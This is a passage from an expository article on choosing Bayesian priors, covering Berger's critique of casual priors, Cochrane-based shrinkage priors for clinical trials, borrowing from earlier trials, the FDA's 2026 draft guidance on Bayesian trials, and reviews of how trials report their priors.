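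They also argue that formal rules fail when data sets are large but the effects are small, because the rules rely on approximations that need a strong signal. The birth example supports them, since the reference prior for a normal measurement with a known error is flat. Berger could answer that the flat prior correctly shows what can be inferred from the survey alone, and that nobody should ignore good birth records. But a reader who wants to know whether beautiful parents have more daughters needs the analysis that uses those records.

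More data doesn't always remove the prior's influence. In some models of how a quantity varies across a region, even very dense measurements within that region can't distinguish large variation over long distances from small variation over short ones. The prior therefore continues to affect the estimates of both the size of the variation and the distance over which it occurs.

Priors that look sensible one at a time can also imply absurd predictions together. Suppose a regression predicts each patient's log-odds from 20 unrelated predictors, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If every coefficient has a normal prior with standard deviation 1.5, a typical patient's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5 × √20 ≈ 6.7. Together, these priors put about half their probability on success rates below 1% or above 99%, compared with 0.2% when the same prior is placed directly on a single log-odds.

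Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, recommend priors that keep the spread of predictions stable as a model grows. In the example, this would reduce each coefficient's standard deviation to 1.5/√20, or 0.34. In their simulations, large models with these priors usually predicted new data at least as well as smaller models chosen by standard selection methods. They conclude that if dropping predictors improves predictions, the analyst should suspect the prior on the full model.

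### Penalised complexity priors

Daniel Simpson and colleagues worked on a general recipe for weakly informative priors, called penalised complexity priors. A complicated model often contains a simpler one as a special case. For example, a model in which hospitals have different success rates reduces to one with a single rate if the standard deviation between hospitals is zero. A penalised complexity prior favors the simpler model unless the data support the extra complexity.

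Suppose ξ is the quantity that controls the complexity, with ξ = 0 giving the simpler model. The distance between the two models is

d(ξ) = √(2 × KL(ξ))

where KL(ξ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much information is lost by using the simpler model when the more complicated one is true. The prior on the distance is exponential, so each additional unit of distance reduces the density by the same factor. Converting this into a prior on ξ gives

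π(ξ) = λ × exp(−λ × d(ξ)) × |d′(ξ)|

The analyst sets λ by choosing a large value U and a small probability α that the quantity exceeds it.

For the standard deviation σ between hospitals, the distance is proportional to σ, so the prior on σ is itself exponential. Its rate is

λ = −log(α)/U

Suppose success rates vary between hospitals on the log-odds scale. If a typical hospital has a success rate of 50%, then σ = 1 means that 95% of hospitals have rates between 12% and 88%. An analyst who thinks this much variation very unlikely might choose U = 1 and α = 0.01, which gives λ = 4.6. The prior median is σ = 0.15, at which 95% of hospitals would have rates between 43% and 57%.

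The recipe combines a formal rule with a judgement that a doctor can understand and dispute. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt call the theoretical argument for this distance heuristic, though they say it has worked reasonably well in the cases people have examined. They also acknowledge that statisticians disagree about how much probability to give large values of σ. Some want heavier tails for good theoretical performance, but a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1 gives more than 1% probability to standard deviations above 50, which would rarely produce believable data.

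### Berger's charge of pseudo-Bayes

Berger had complained in 2004 that many people praise subjective analysis but then use priors they have chosen casually. He called such work pseudo-Bayes. It uses the Bayesian machinery but lacks the guarantees of good performance that come with either an extensive elicitation or a well-studied objective prior. He objected to several common practices:

- Analysts use constant priors, which can give improper posteriors. Simulation software can make this hard to notice.
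- They replace an improper prior with a vague proper one. If the improper prior would have given an improper posterior, this only hides the problem, as often happens with variances between groups.
- They squeeze an unknown quantity onto the range from 0 to 1 and put a flat prior on the result. This is equivalent to choosing a particular informative prior without admitting it.
- They centre the prior on the data and make it just wide enough to cover the likelihood, which uses the data twice.
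- They adjust the prior until the answer "looks nice". Berger considered this perhaps the most questionable practice of all, and said that anyone who does it should at least disclose it.

Another common practice is to restrict a flat prior to a wide range, and the ten-patient example shows why this can fail. A flat prior on the log-odds is the same as Haldane's prior, so its posterior is improper if all ten patients fail to respond. Restricting the log-odds to between −10 and 10 makes the posterior proper, with a mean success rate of 1.4%. Limits of −20 and 20 seem just as reasonable but give a mean of 0.6%, so the answer depends on the analyst's arbitrary choice of limits. But if three of the ten patients respond, both pairs of limits give a mean of 30%.

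Berger admitted that pseudo-Bayes methods can be extremely effective, but said that analysts must validate them in some other way. In his 2006 rejoinder, he was harsher about people who claim to be subjectivists but use vague priors that specialists know are terrible. He wrote that they use subjectivism "as a shield to hide ignorance". When these analysts test other priors, they often vary something irrelevant. In what he called his more provocative moments, he claimed that objective Bayesians are the only true subjectivists, because they refuse to use subjectivism in this way.

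In *JIM BERGER ON JIM BERGER!* (2011), Berger explained that careful subjectivists and careful objectivists work hard on their priors, but many new users have no training in either approach. Having learned that true subjective priors are safe, he said, these users assume that any proper prior must be safe too. Stephen Senn similarly warned in *Comment on article by Gelman* (2008) that using priors doesn't by itself make someone coherent in Savage's sense.

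### The replies

O'Hagan, who uses weakly informative priors in place of a full subjective analysis, warned against overstating their role. Berger thought this use was uncomfortably close to pseudo-Bayes. Berger also guessed that 99% of users would choose a "weakly informative" option if software offered one, so its designers should make sure it is a good one. His concern is still relevant because brms and rstanarm have such different default priors.

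Draper asked what evidence Berger had that objective priors are less sensitive when data are scarce. The ten-patient example supports his doubt, because after no successes the posterior mean is 4.5% with the Jeffreys prior and 8.3% with the flat one. Draper also conjectured that a sensible prior chosen to span the likelihood would have done as well as the Jeffreys prior in Berger's diagnosis example. Berger replied that if such a prior is too narrow, the analyst nearly counts every observation twice, and if it is too wide, it behaves like a constant prior. He wanted objective Bayesians to find the right width for each kind of problem.

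Draper's other argument was that a diffuse prior can predict badly if future cases differ from past ones. In 1992, a Scottish trial with 311 patients found that a clot-dissolving drug reduced deaths after heart attacks by 49%. Stuart Pocock and David Spiegelhalter combined this result with a strong prior based on trials of similar drugs, and predicted that later research would put the reduction for the whole class at about 27%. A large review in 2000 found a 17% reduction, much closer to their prediction than to the trial's estimate.

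Gelman agreed with much of Berger's article but thought it privileged certain improper priors. He preferred proper priors and wanted analysts to check their models. He later added that Berger must be criticising something other than what Gelman calls weakly informative priors, which are meant to prevent ridiculous answers.

Berger and Gelman meant different things by "weakly informative". Berger's 2011 example was a constant prior over a very large range, which rules out almost nothing. His criticism of such priors is right, and Gelman's birth example supports it. The criticism has less force against a normal prior with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, chosen because of what birth records show. But nobody has studied the long-run performance of every such custom prior, so anyone who uses one still has to provide the validation Berger asked for.

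### Replacing the words "subjective" and "objective"

In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), Gelman and the statistician Christian Hennig proposed replacing "objectivity" with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and "subjectivity" with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. A single analysis can have all of these virtues, whereas the old labels imply a trade-off.

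The new terms are more useful for criticising a particular prior than the label "subjective", which conveys little about the informative prior in the birth example. A reader learns more by asking whether its authors explained where the number came from, whether the prior fits the birth records, and whether someone who expected a larger effect would get a different answer.

The Bayesian statistician Christian Robert (2017), in *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"*, doubted that new terms would make the subjective side of statistics any clearer to everyday users, and he didn't regard consensus as a necessary virtue. His second point is a good one, because a whole field can agree on a flat prior out of habit. The list of virtues also lacks guidance for when they conflict, for instance when the prior that fits reality best is one that few people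 in the field accept.

### Checking priors in 2025 and 2026

Recent guidance treats choosing a prior as one step in a cycle of building, checking and revising models. Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025), in *Statistical Workflow*, note that even a default prior contains information, because it reflects the kinds of problems its designers had in mind. They describe priors as soft constraints that keep estimates stable when data are sparse. An analyst who rejects them can accept very noisy estimates, remove parameters from the model or add data from elsewhere. A weakly informative prior is often a milder assumption than the last two options require, since removing a parameter means being certain that it is zero and adding older data means assuming that nothing has changed.

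Prior predictive checks are better at finding priors that are too wide than priors that are too narrow. Bürkner and Vehtari's sleep study illustrates the difference. They estimate how much reaction times slow with each day of sleep deprivation, using three priors centred on zero:

| Prior for the daily slowing | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 20 ms | 11.3 ms | 7.7 to 15.0 ms |
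| Student's t, 7 degrees of freedom, scale 1 ms | 8.1 ms | 2.9 to 12.5 ms |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 ms | 2.3 ms | 0.4 to 4.1 ms |

The narrowest prior would probably pass a predictive check, because reaction times that hardly change from day to day look ordinary. Yet its interval doesn't overlap with the wide prior's. The t distribution has a similar width but heavier tails, so the data can pull the estimate much further from zero.

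Analysts can catch this problem with a sensitivity analysis. One method, power-scaling, strengthens or weakens the prior by raising its density to a power slightly above or below 1, then measures how much the posterior changes. For a larger change, the optimist in the ten-patient example could raise his Beta(12, 8) prior to the power 1/2, which gives Beta(6.5, 4.5). His posterior mean falls from 0.500 to 0.452 with ten patients, but only from 0.306 to 0.303 with a thousand.

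The R package priorsense applies this method to models fitted in Stan. *bayprior* (2026) describes a newer package that looks for conflicts between conjugate priors and data before the analyst fits a model. Prior predictive checks usually take predictor values from an existing data set, which an analyst may not have when choosing the prior. *PriorWeaver* (2025) avoids this problem by having analysts first construct a plausible data set. It then derives priors from that data set and shows analysts what those priors predict, which could include negative incomes.

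Power-scaling can also miss sensitivity to the prior. A flat prior raised to any power is still flat, so the posterior doesn't change, even in the birth example, where a different prior changes the conclusion completely. The analyst has to try a different kind of prior to detect this sensitivity.

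## Priors estimated from earlier studies, and what drug regulators accept

The flat prior went wrong in the birth example because it left out the information in birth records. In medicine, the comparable information comes from earlier trials. If thousands of trials show how often treatments have large, small or negligible effects, an analyst can use that distribution as the prior for the next trial. Fisher accepted Bayes' theorem where the prior is a known frequency, so this approach might satisfy people who distrust priors based on either personal beliefs or formal rules.

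### A prior from 23,551 trials

The largest collection of studies used to estimate priors is the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, which gathers evidence on medical treatments. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2021) uses the main effectiveness result from each of 23,551 randomised trials in the database. Other researchers had already used the database to estimate how much results vary between trials of the same treatment.

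Trials of painkillers and of cancer drugs measure different things, so the three statisticians divided each estimated effect by its standard error. This gives a z-value, and a z-value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. Dividing the true effect by the same standard error gives the signal-to-noise ratio. Nobody can observe this ratio, but it has a simple relationship to the z-value:

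z = signal-to-noise ratio + random error

The error is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1, so the variance of the z-values is about 1 larger than that of the true signal-to-noise ratios. Van Zwet and his co-authors described the z-values as a mixture of four normal distributions centred on zero, then subtracted 1 from the variance of each to get the prior for the signal-to-noise ratio. For example, the third distribution had a standard deviation of 2.38, so the matching one in the prior has a standard deviation of √(2.38² − 1), or 2.16. Because the prior is centred on zero, it gives the new treatment and the control equal chances of being better.

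| Component | Share of trials | Standard deviation of the signal-to-noise ratio | Share of the estimate kept | Probability of this component if z = 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 0.61 | 27% | 26% |
| 2 | 31% | 1.42 | 67% | 36% |
| 3 | 30% | 2.16 | 82% | 34% |
| 4 | 7% | 5.64 | 97% | 4% |

If a trial comes from a component with standard deviation τ, the posterior mean is a share τ²/(τ² + 1) of the observed effect. Nobody knows which component a trial comes from, so the analyst averages the four shares, weighted by the probabilities in the last column. For a result just past significance, the average is 63%. If a drug appears to lower blood pressure by 10 points with a z-value of 1.96, the posterior mean is 6.3 points. Statisticians call this pull towards zero shrinkage. The prior has less effect on the direction of the result. The probability that the drug lowers blood pressure at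 all is 93%, compared with 97.5% under a flat prior.

The shrinkage is this strong because most of the trials had low power, meaning little chance of detecting the treatment's true effect. Trialists usually plan for 80% or 90% power, but the estimated median was 13%. Many treatments work less well than people hoped, so the low power doesn't mean that trialists miscalculated their sample sizes. When a trial with low power does reach significance, chance has usually exaggerated its result.

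van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, used the same distribution to work out what a P value between 0.01 and 0.05 implies for a typical trial:

- There is a 50% chance that the trial overestimates the effect by at least 56%.
- The usual 95% confidence interval contains the true effect 90% of the time.
- An exact repeat of the trial has a 37% chance of a significant result in the same direction.
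- The estimate has the right sign 95% of the time.

*Understanding p values* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, describes two valid ways to read a P value. The classical reading assumes the treatment has no effect, while the second averages over the effects that past trials suggest.

The 2021 paper applies the prior to ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, a trial that compared two ways of guiding treatment for septic shock. The estimated hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death in the two groups, was 0.75 in favour of the new strategy. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.02, so the result just missed significance, and the investigators concluded that the strategy did not reduce deaths. With the Cochrane prior, the estimate shrinks toward 1, to about 0.84, and the probability that the strategy reduces deaths is 91%, compared with 96% under a flat prior. Neither prior supports the investigators'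 conclusion, so in this case reporting a posterior probability matters more than the choice between the two priors.

The prior describes the signal-to-noise ratio, so the analyst has to multiply it by the trial's standard error to get a prior for the effect itself. Like the Jeffreys prior, the prior for the effect therefore depends on the design of the study. If the investigators enrol four times as many patients, the standard error halves, and so does the width of this prior, although nothing about the drug has changed. The usual defence is that trialists who expect small effects plan large trials, so a trial's size is some evidence about the likely effect. That is reasonable for a typical trial, but not for one that is large for some other reason, such as the need to detect a rare side effect.

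### A separate prior for cancer trials

Phase III trials are the large, late-stage trials that most often change medical practice or lead to a drug's approval. Sherry, Msaouel and colleagues (2024), in *Evidenced-Based Prior for Estimating the Treatment Effect of Phase III Randomized Trials*, built a prior from 415 phase III cancer trials with 338,600 patients, using the same method as van Zwet, a co-author. The median power was 49%, much higher than in the Cochrane trials, so this prior shrinks estimates less.

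The researchers defined a clinically meaningful benefit as a hazard ratio below 0.8. In all 216 trials that claimed the new treatment was superior, the treatment had at least a 90% probability of some benefit, but in only 114 (53%) did it have at least a 90% probability of a benefit that large. A drug whose true hazard ratio is 0.79 would rarely pass the stricter test. Under this prior, the new treatment also had more than a 90% probability of being better than the control in 34 of the 199 trials that did not claim superiority.

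Two newer trials show what these probabilities add to a P value. GEMPAX compared two treatments for pancreatic cancer and found a hazard ratio for death of 0.87, with a P value of 0.41. A trial of two radiation schedules for lung cancer found 0.94, with a P value of 0.59. Neither result is close to significant, but the probability that the treatments differ by less than a clinically meaningful amount is 75% for GEMPAX and 95% for the radiation trial, which had a smaller standard error. Only the radiation trial gives good evidence that the choice between its two treatments makes little difference.

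### Does the new trial resemble the old ones?

These priors are observed frequencies, but applying one to a new trial requires the judgement that de Finetti called exchangeability. For van Zwet and his co-authors, this means that before seeing the result, the analyst has no reason to expect the trial's statistical properties to differ from those of a trial drawn at random from the database. In a preprint of their paper, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) admitted that both Bayesians and frequentists might reject this. A frequentist might not want to mix a trial with thousands of unrelated ones, and a Bayesian might have far more information about the drug than a broad average provides.

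The choice of comparison trials can change the answer considerably. In *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020), van Zwet and Gelman estimated a prior from 178 placebo-controlled phase III trials in the Cochrane database. At a z-value of 1.96, this prior divides the estimate by only 1.15, so the 10-point fall in blood pressure becomes 8.7 points instead of 6.3. Sherry and colleagues similarly found that the general Cochrane prior seemed to overcorrect cancer trials. They also warn against using their own prior for phase II trials, secondary outcomes or diseases other than cancer.

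A narrow group of past trials resembles the new one more closely, but it contains less data and gives the analyst more freedom to pick a favourable group. In *How large should the next study be?*, Van Zwet and the epidemiologist Steven Goodman propose using the whole database by default. They accept that specific information can justify a different prior, but say it would need to be high-quality evidence to win general agreement. This default makes it harder to pick a favourable group, but the two phase III priors suggest that an analyst will often have good reason to depart from it.

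The method assumes that each trial's estimate is right on average, but the old results may be biased even if the new trial resembles the old ones. *A new large-scale meta-epidemiological study on bias in randomized trials* (Savovic, Turner and colleagues, 2015) examined 2,815 trials and found that those with doubtful or poorly described randomisation gave odds ratios about 9% more favourable than the others. Trials with disappointing results may also go unpublished, in which case true power is even lower than 13% and the prior shrinks estimates too little. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) reanalysed the 23,551 z-values with a correction for selective reporting and found signs of limited publication bias. The correction used only 6,119 of the results, and the estimates became much less precise.

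Trials also change over time. *Statistical power in clinical trials of interventions*, a study of psychiatric trials in the Cochrane database, found that median power had risen somewhat but remained far below 80%. A prior estimated from decades of trials may therefore shrink a modern trial's estimate too much. In the cancer trials, however, z-values appeared stable from 2004 to 2020.

The best evidence for the Cochrane prior comes from *Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials*, in which Van Zwet, Lu Tian and Robert Tibshirani compared the shrunken estimates with the usual ones. Many trials in the database belong to meta-analyses, which combine several trials of the same treatment and so give a better idea of the true effect, and the comparison relied on these. The shrunken estimates had smaller errors, less bias in the size of the effect and better coverage,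 whether or not the trial had reached significance. This is the kind of validation Berger wanted for custom priors. It shows that the prior works on average for trials in the database, but the prior may still not suit a particular new drug.

For a barely significant result, both Cochrane priors are more believable than a flat prior, which in effect assumes that enormous effects are common. But they shrink the estimate by different amounts, so it would be sensible to report the results from both. Some advocates think the argument for using past trials is already overwhelming, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023), another post on Gelman's blog, quotes the view that it is "kind of irresponsible now not to use the information" from thousands of earlier trials.

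### Borrowing from earlier trials of the same drug

An analyst may also have earlier results for the drug being studied. These are usually more relevant than a database of unrelated treatments, but there are far fewer of them, so a single misleading trial can distort the prior more.

Suppose the optimist's Beta(12, 8) prior in the ten-patient example comes from a pilot study with 12 successes in 20 patients, counted at full weight. If the analyst doubts that the pilot patients resemble the new ones, she can use a power prior, which multiplies the weight of each earlier patient by a fixed factor. With a factor of one half, the pilot counts as 6 successes in 10 patients, and the prior is Beta(6, 4).

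A power prior applies the same discount whatever the new data show, whereas a mixture prior can adjust to them. A mixture prior gives starting weights to a prior from the pilot and a vague prior, and Bayes' theorem then raises the weight of whichever predicted the new data better. The table shows posterior means for a mixture that starts with equal weights on Beta(12, 8) and the flat prior.

| Successes in ten new patients | Flat prior | Pilot at full weight | Pilot at half weight | Mixture | Final weight on the pilot in the mixture |
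|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.583 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.595 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.401 | 41% |
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.087 | 1% |

When no new patient responds, the new data are very unlikely under the pilot's prior, which statisticians call prior-data conflict. Giving the pilot full weight still produces an estimated success rate of 40%, which few doctors would believe, while the mixture prior gives the pilot almost no weight.

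Three successes in ten conflicts less obviously with the pilot, and the starting weights matter more in that case. If the analyst had given the pilot a weight of 90% instead of 50%, the posterior mean would have been 0.477 instead of 0.401. For a quantity with no upper limit, an extremely wide vague part gives little probability to any particular result, so the mixture relies heavily on the earlier trial even when the new data conflict with it. An analyst who widens the vague part to be cautious can therefore end up borrowing more from the earlier trial.

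Frequentists have developed similar safeguards. *Beyond Exchangeability* (2026) describes a method for adding outside control patients to a randomised trial. The method takes a weighted average of two estimates, one that includes the outside patients and one that uses only the trial data. If the two disagree systematically, the estimate that includes outside patients gets almost no weight.

Neither discounting method corrects for selection. Companies usually go on to a large trial because a smaller one looked promising, and the Cochrane results suggest that barely significant trials tend to exaggerate their effects. An analyst who uses the promising result as a prior carries the exaggeration into the new analysis. The new data may not reveal it, because a moderately exaggerated effect conflicts with them only mildly. Shrinking the earlier result before borrowing from it would help.

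### The FDA's draft guidance

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs can go on sale in the United States, published draft guidance on these methods. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) concerns trials that use Bayesian methods for their main conclusions about a drug's effectiveness and safety. It describes three kinds of prior:

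- **Noninformative and minimally informative priors** express general uncertainty. The guidance accepts that there are several ways to construct them and that none is universally preferred. It warns that they can strongly affect an estimate when the data contain little information about it, and that a prior may have unintended implications on another scale, which was Fisher's objection.
- **Sceptical priors** express doubt about very large effects. They could suit a drug whose close relatives have failed in trials, or one that is likely to improve only slightly on existing treatments. The guidance notes that they have not been standard practice in drug development.
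- **Informative priors** borrow from outside the trial and need the strongest justification. Companies have proposed them most often for children and rare diseases, where large trials are difficult. The agency will consider other uses case by case.

Companies should specify the prior in full in the trial's protocol. If it is informative, they should also describe every source they used, any they excluded and why, and any evidence that the drug may not work. They should explain how much weight the prior carries, for instance by giving its effective sample size, and what they will do if it conflicts with the data. After the trial, they should report the results under other reasonable priors, including ones that borrow more or less from earlier studies. This would answer Berger's complaint that published subjective analyses seldom explain their priors.

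The guidance gives expert opinion a small role. It lists consensus opinions last among possible sources, after trial data, laboratory studies and medical records. It says that a formal elicitation may help "in some cases", but only as a way to decide how much to borrow, and that companies should consult the agency first. This is close to Berger's view that regulators have good reason to leave out the opinions of a company's own scientists. But the guidance isn't fully objectivist, because somebody still has to judge how relevant the earlier evidence is.

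The FDA guidance's example of borrowing from an earlier trial of the same drug is REBYOTA, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria that prevents repeated infections with *Clostridioides difficile*. The main analysis of the phase III trial formally included data from an earlier placebo-controlled phase II trial, and it supported the drug's effectiveness. The FDA approved the drug in 2022, so it had accepted an informative prior in a pivotal trial years before it wrote the guidance. However, the guidance doesn't report the results from the phase III data alone, so we can't tell from this example whether the prior changed the decision.

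For trials in children, the guidance says that discounting the results from adults is often essential. At full weight, those results would often meet the usual standard for success before any child had taken part, and they could then outweigh the results of the children's trial. The guidance suggests a prior centred on the benefit seen in adults but with more uncertainty. In supporting analyses for two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, reviewers allowed borrowing from adults because the disease works similarly in children, although it progresses differently.

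### When must a trial control false positives?

A conventional drug trial limits the chance of declaring success for a useless drug to 2.5%. A Bayesian trial can instead count as a success when the posterior probability of a sufficiently large benefit exceeds a threshold. The two standards conflict when the trial's prior borrows information from earlier studies.

Suppose an earlier trial of the same size had a z-value of 2, and the analyst combines it with the new trial at full weight. If success requires a 97.5% posterior probability of benefit, the new trial needs a z-value of only 0.77. A useless drug would reach that value 22% of the time. To bring this rate back to 2.5%, the agency would have to raise the threshold to about 99.7%. The new trial would then need a z-value of 1.96, the same as without the earlier trial, so strict control of false positives removes the benefit of borrowing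 from earlier data.

The guidance allows companies to give up this control if the agency agrees, an option that mainly concerns trials with informative priors. Companies can then set the threshold by interpreting the posterior probability directly or by weighing benefits and risks. They should also simulate how often a declaration of success would be correct under various assumptions about the drug. For complex adaptive designs that don't combine sources of information, the guidance says that conventional error control "may be appropriate", and it may also be useful with noninformative priors.

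The argument for giving up the conventional limit is sound if the earlier evidence is relevant and the prior represents it fairly. The 22% risk applies only if the drug is useless, and the earlier trial is some evidence that it isn't. But the risk is a serious concern if the earlier result was a lucky one that the company chose to follow up. In the guidance, regulators ask companies to show that they didn't select favourable studies, but this can't easily correct for the fact that unpromising drugs never reach this stage.

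### Reactions to the guidance

Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek welcomed the draft in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (JAMA, March 2026). They liked its description of the prior as information from before the study rather than as a subjective belief, and they called the change on false positives a major break from the past. In their reading, the agency still "insists" on conventional error control when the prior is noninformative, which is stronger than the guidance's own wording. Ji reports in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) that the biostatistician Frank Harrell objects to tying Bayesian decisions to false-positive rates at all.

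Gelman and his co-authors worry that companies could build optimism into an analysis by choosing a favourable prior. They propose that the prior should be clearly stated and that readers should be able to assess its influence on the result. These rules would expose a favourable prior, but a regulator would still have to decide whether it was reasonable. A default such as the Cochrane prior could be a useful comparison, though they don't propose this in the article.

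They would also use Bayesian methods well beyond studies of children and rare diseases. In February 2026, the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine because the company hadn't compared it with high-dose vaccines in older adults. The agency reversed the decision a week later. The three authors argue that data from other flu vaccine trials could have informed a prior for older adults, and that a reanalysis could have weighed the risks and benefits without a new trial.

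Industry groups also supported the FDA's guidance but wanted it to apply more widely and require less paperwork, according to *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). The trade group PhRMA argued that noninformative priors contain less information to justify, so heavy documentation could discourage companies from using them. This argument is fair for a success rate in a large trial but less convincing when data are sparse.

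The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, another trade group, asked the agency to clarify when it expects conventional error control and when such control is optional. The American Academy of Pediatrics wanted the guidance to distinguish between age groups, because adult data may be more relevant to teenagers than to small children.

The guidance doesn't appear to be final yet. The Federal Register (2026) gave 13 March as the deadline for comments to be considered before the agency started on the final version. On 5 June, *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), in the trade newsletter Clinical Leader, still called it a draft. Even a final version would only make recommendations, and companies could propose other approaches.

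European regulators are at an earlier stage. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026), also from January, mostly lists questions, including how companies should justify a prior, how much weight it should carry, and which error rates could replace the conventional one when a trial borrows from earlier studies. It also suggests finding the "tipping point" at which a prior becomes favourable enough for the trial to succeed, so that regulators can judge whether such a prior is plausible. The agency plans to publish a draft of the reflection paper in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028.

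## How applied researchers choose their priors

Berger had only an impression that most applied Bayesian work uses objective priors, but several teams have since counted the kinds of priors used in published analyses. The recent counts, which come from clinical trials, suggest that Berger was right that few analysts base their priors on anyone's beliefs, but that many of the priors they use instead are ones he would call casual.

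### Vague priors in clinical trials

*Bayesian analysis in confirmatory clinical trials* (Turner, Tweed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 trials published from 2019 to 2024 that were intended to influence medical practice and used Bayesian methods for their main analysis. *A systematic review of sample size determination in Bayesian randomized clinical trials* (Marks, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) also included earlier phases of research, and found 164 completed trials that had started recruiting since December 2009. It mainly examined how trialists decide how many patients to enrol, but it also classified the priors.

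| Prior in the main analysis | Turner and colleagues | Marks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, noninformative or weakly informative only | 44 (64%) | 116 (71%) |
| Informative or sceptical for at least one quantity | 15 (22%) | 31 (19%) |
| Missing or unclear | 10 (14%) | 17 (10%) |

Turner's team counted 57 trials with clearly described priors, but their other figures add up only if there were 59. The figure of 44 is based on 59.

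The two samples cover some of the same years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. COVID-19 trials made up 31% of the larger sample, and Turner and colleagues warn that the pandemic years may not be typical. They also searched only one database. Marks's team searched five, but included only trials published in English and used a computer classifier to screen most abstracts. Even with these limits, it is unlikely that most trials used informative priors.

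The first row of the table needs more caution because it mixes very different priors. Marks and colleagues mostly accepted the authors' own labels. Where there were none, they counted a normal prior centred on zero as noninformative if its standard deviation was at least 10. On the log-odds scale, the prior with a standard deviation of 10 is the one that gave a 78% chance that all ten patients would have the same outcome. The row also groups Jeffreys priors chosen for their coverage with wide normal priors copied from old programs. Berger advised trusting the formal methods and being wary of the casual ones, and the counts don't separate the two. But Turner's team found that authors rarely justified their vague priors, which suggests that convenience is the more common reason.

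The reasons authors give for using Bayesian methods help explain the pattern. Of the 57 trials in Turner's review with a stated reason, 28 used these methods to state the probability that a treatment works, 27 to allow a flexible design, such as one that can stop early, and only nine to borrow information from elsewhere. A vague prior is enough for the first two purposes. It also avoids a dispute with reviewers or readers, who may later criticise an informative prior for leaving out somebody's view.

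### How often trialists ask experts

Most informative priors come from earlier data. Of the 15 trials with informative priors in Turner's review, ten borrowed from data outside the trial. Three used a prior that represented a hypothetical point of view, such as a sceptic's, and one used an expected response rate with little explanation of its source. Only one used elicited opinions. Marks and colleagues counted 23 informative priors, excluding sceptical ones. Eighteen relied on historical data and three on expert opinion. Only one of the three trials that used expert opinion reported a formal elicitation. That trial compared two drugs for childhood polyarteritis nodosa, a rare disease of the arteries.

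Each review found one trial with an elicited prior, and the two trials were different, so the true number is probably a little higher than either count, though still tiny.

The trial in Turner's review was ODYSSEY, which tested a drug combination based on dolutegravir in children with HIV. It enrolled 707 children who weighed at least 14 kg and, a year later, 85 smaller ones. The smaller children were too few to analyse alone, so the investigators wanted to borrow from the larger children's results. Before either set of results was available, they asked 13 experienced paediatricians how similar the treatment's effect would be in the two groups. The investigators used the answers only to determine how much the larger children's results should count, and the paediatricians didn't have to say whether the treatment worked.

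*Applying Bayesian methods in clinical trials* (Turner, 2024) describes the same approach in two trials of levofloxacin for preventing tuberculosis, one in adults and one in children. Both trials had fewer cases of tuberculosis than expected, so the investigators asked experts how much the drug's effect was likely to differ between adults and children, and used the answers to decide how much each analysis should borrow from the other trial's data. The FDA's draft guidance leaves the same role for elicitation. The World Health Organization accepted the analysis, which informed its revised guidelines. Turner's 2026 review would miss elicitation of this kind, because it covers only main analyses and this one supplemented a conventional analysis.

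The literature review *Prior Elicitation for Use in Clinical Trial Design and Analysis* lists 16 studies that applied elicitation to phase II or III trials and seven that applied it to earlier-phase trials. Some of these priors incorporated historical data, so this short list would be even shorter under a strict definition of elicitation.

### What authors leave out

*Priors and decision thresholds* (Barret, Liaigre and colleagues, 2025) examined how well investigators reported their priors in 69 phase II and III drug trials published up to September 2022 (not the same 69 as Turner's). The trials made 91 comparisons between treatments. Investigators fully described the prior, including its parameters, in only 54 comparisons (59%), yet they justified it in 74%.

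*Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* (Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues, 2026), the newest review, found 37 trials that borrowed information and took some precaution in case it didn't fit the new data. Five were still at the protocol stage. Here too, trial authors gave a reason for the prior more often (27 trials) than they gave its values (21 trials). A reader may therefore learn that a prior came from an earlier study without learning how strong it was.

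That omission matters because the priors vary so much in strength. Six of the trials used a mixture prior, with a starting weight on the earlier data that ranged from 10% to 95%, and three of the six didn't explain the weight. In eight trials, the prior was worth more patients than the new data. Only 11 of the 37 trials reported a sensitivity analysis. Weru's team left out trials that used only vague priors, so their review can't show how common borrowing is, but the trials they included are the ones in which a reader would most want to see the results under another prior.

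In Turner's review, too, only four of the 15 trials with informative priors reported results under a different prior. Three used vague priors, and one used another informative prior. Descriptions of priors have improved. An earlier review of phase III trials found that 33% gave no information about their priors, whereas Turner's team found the description unclear in 14%.

Barret and colleagues also recorded the posterior probability required to declare a drug effective. This threshold was set in advance for 68% of the comparisons, and it ranged from 70% to 99%, with a median of 95%. A drug with a 93% probability of benefit would therefore meet the threshold in some of these trials but not in others, so the choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of prior when a result is borderline.

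### Psychology and epidemiology up to 2015

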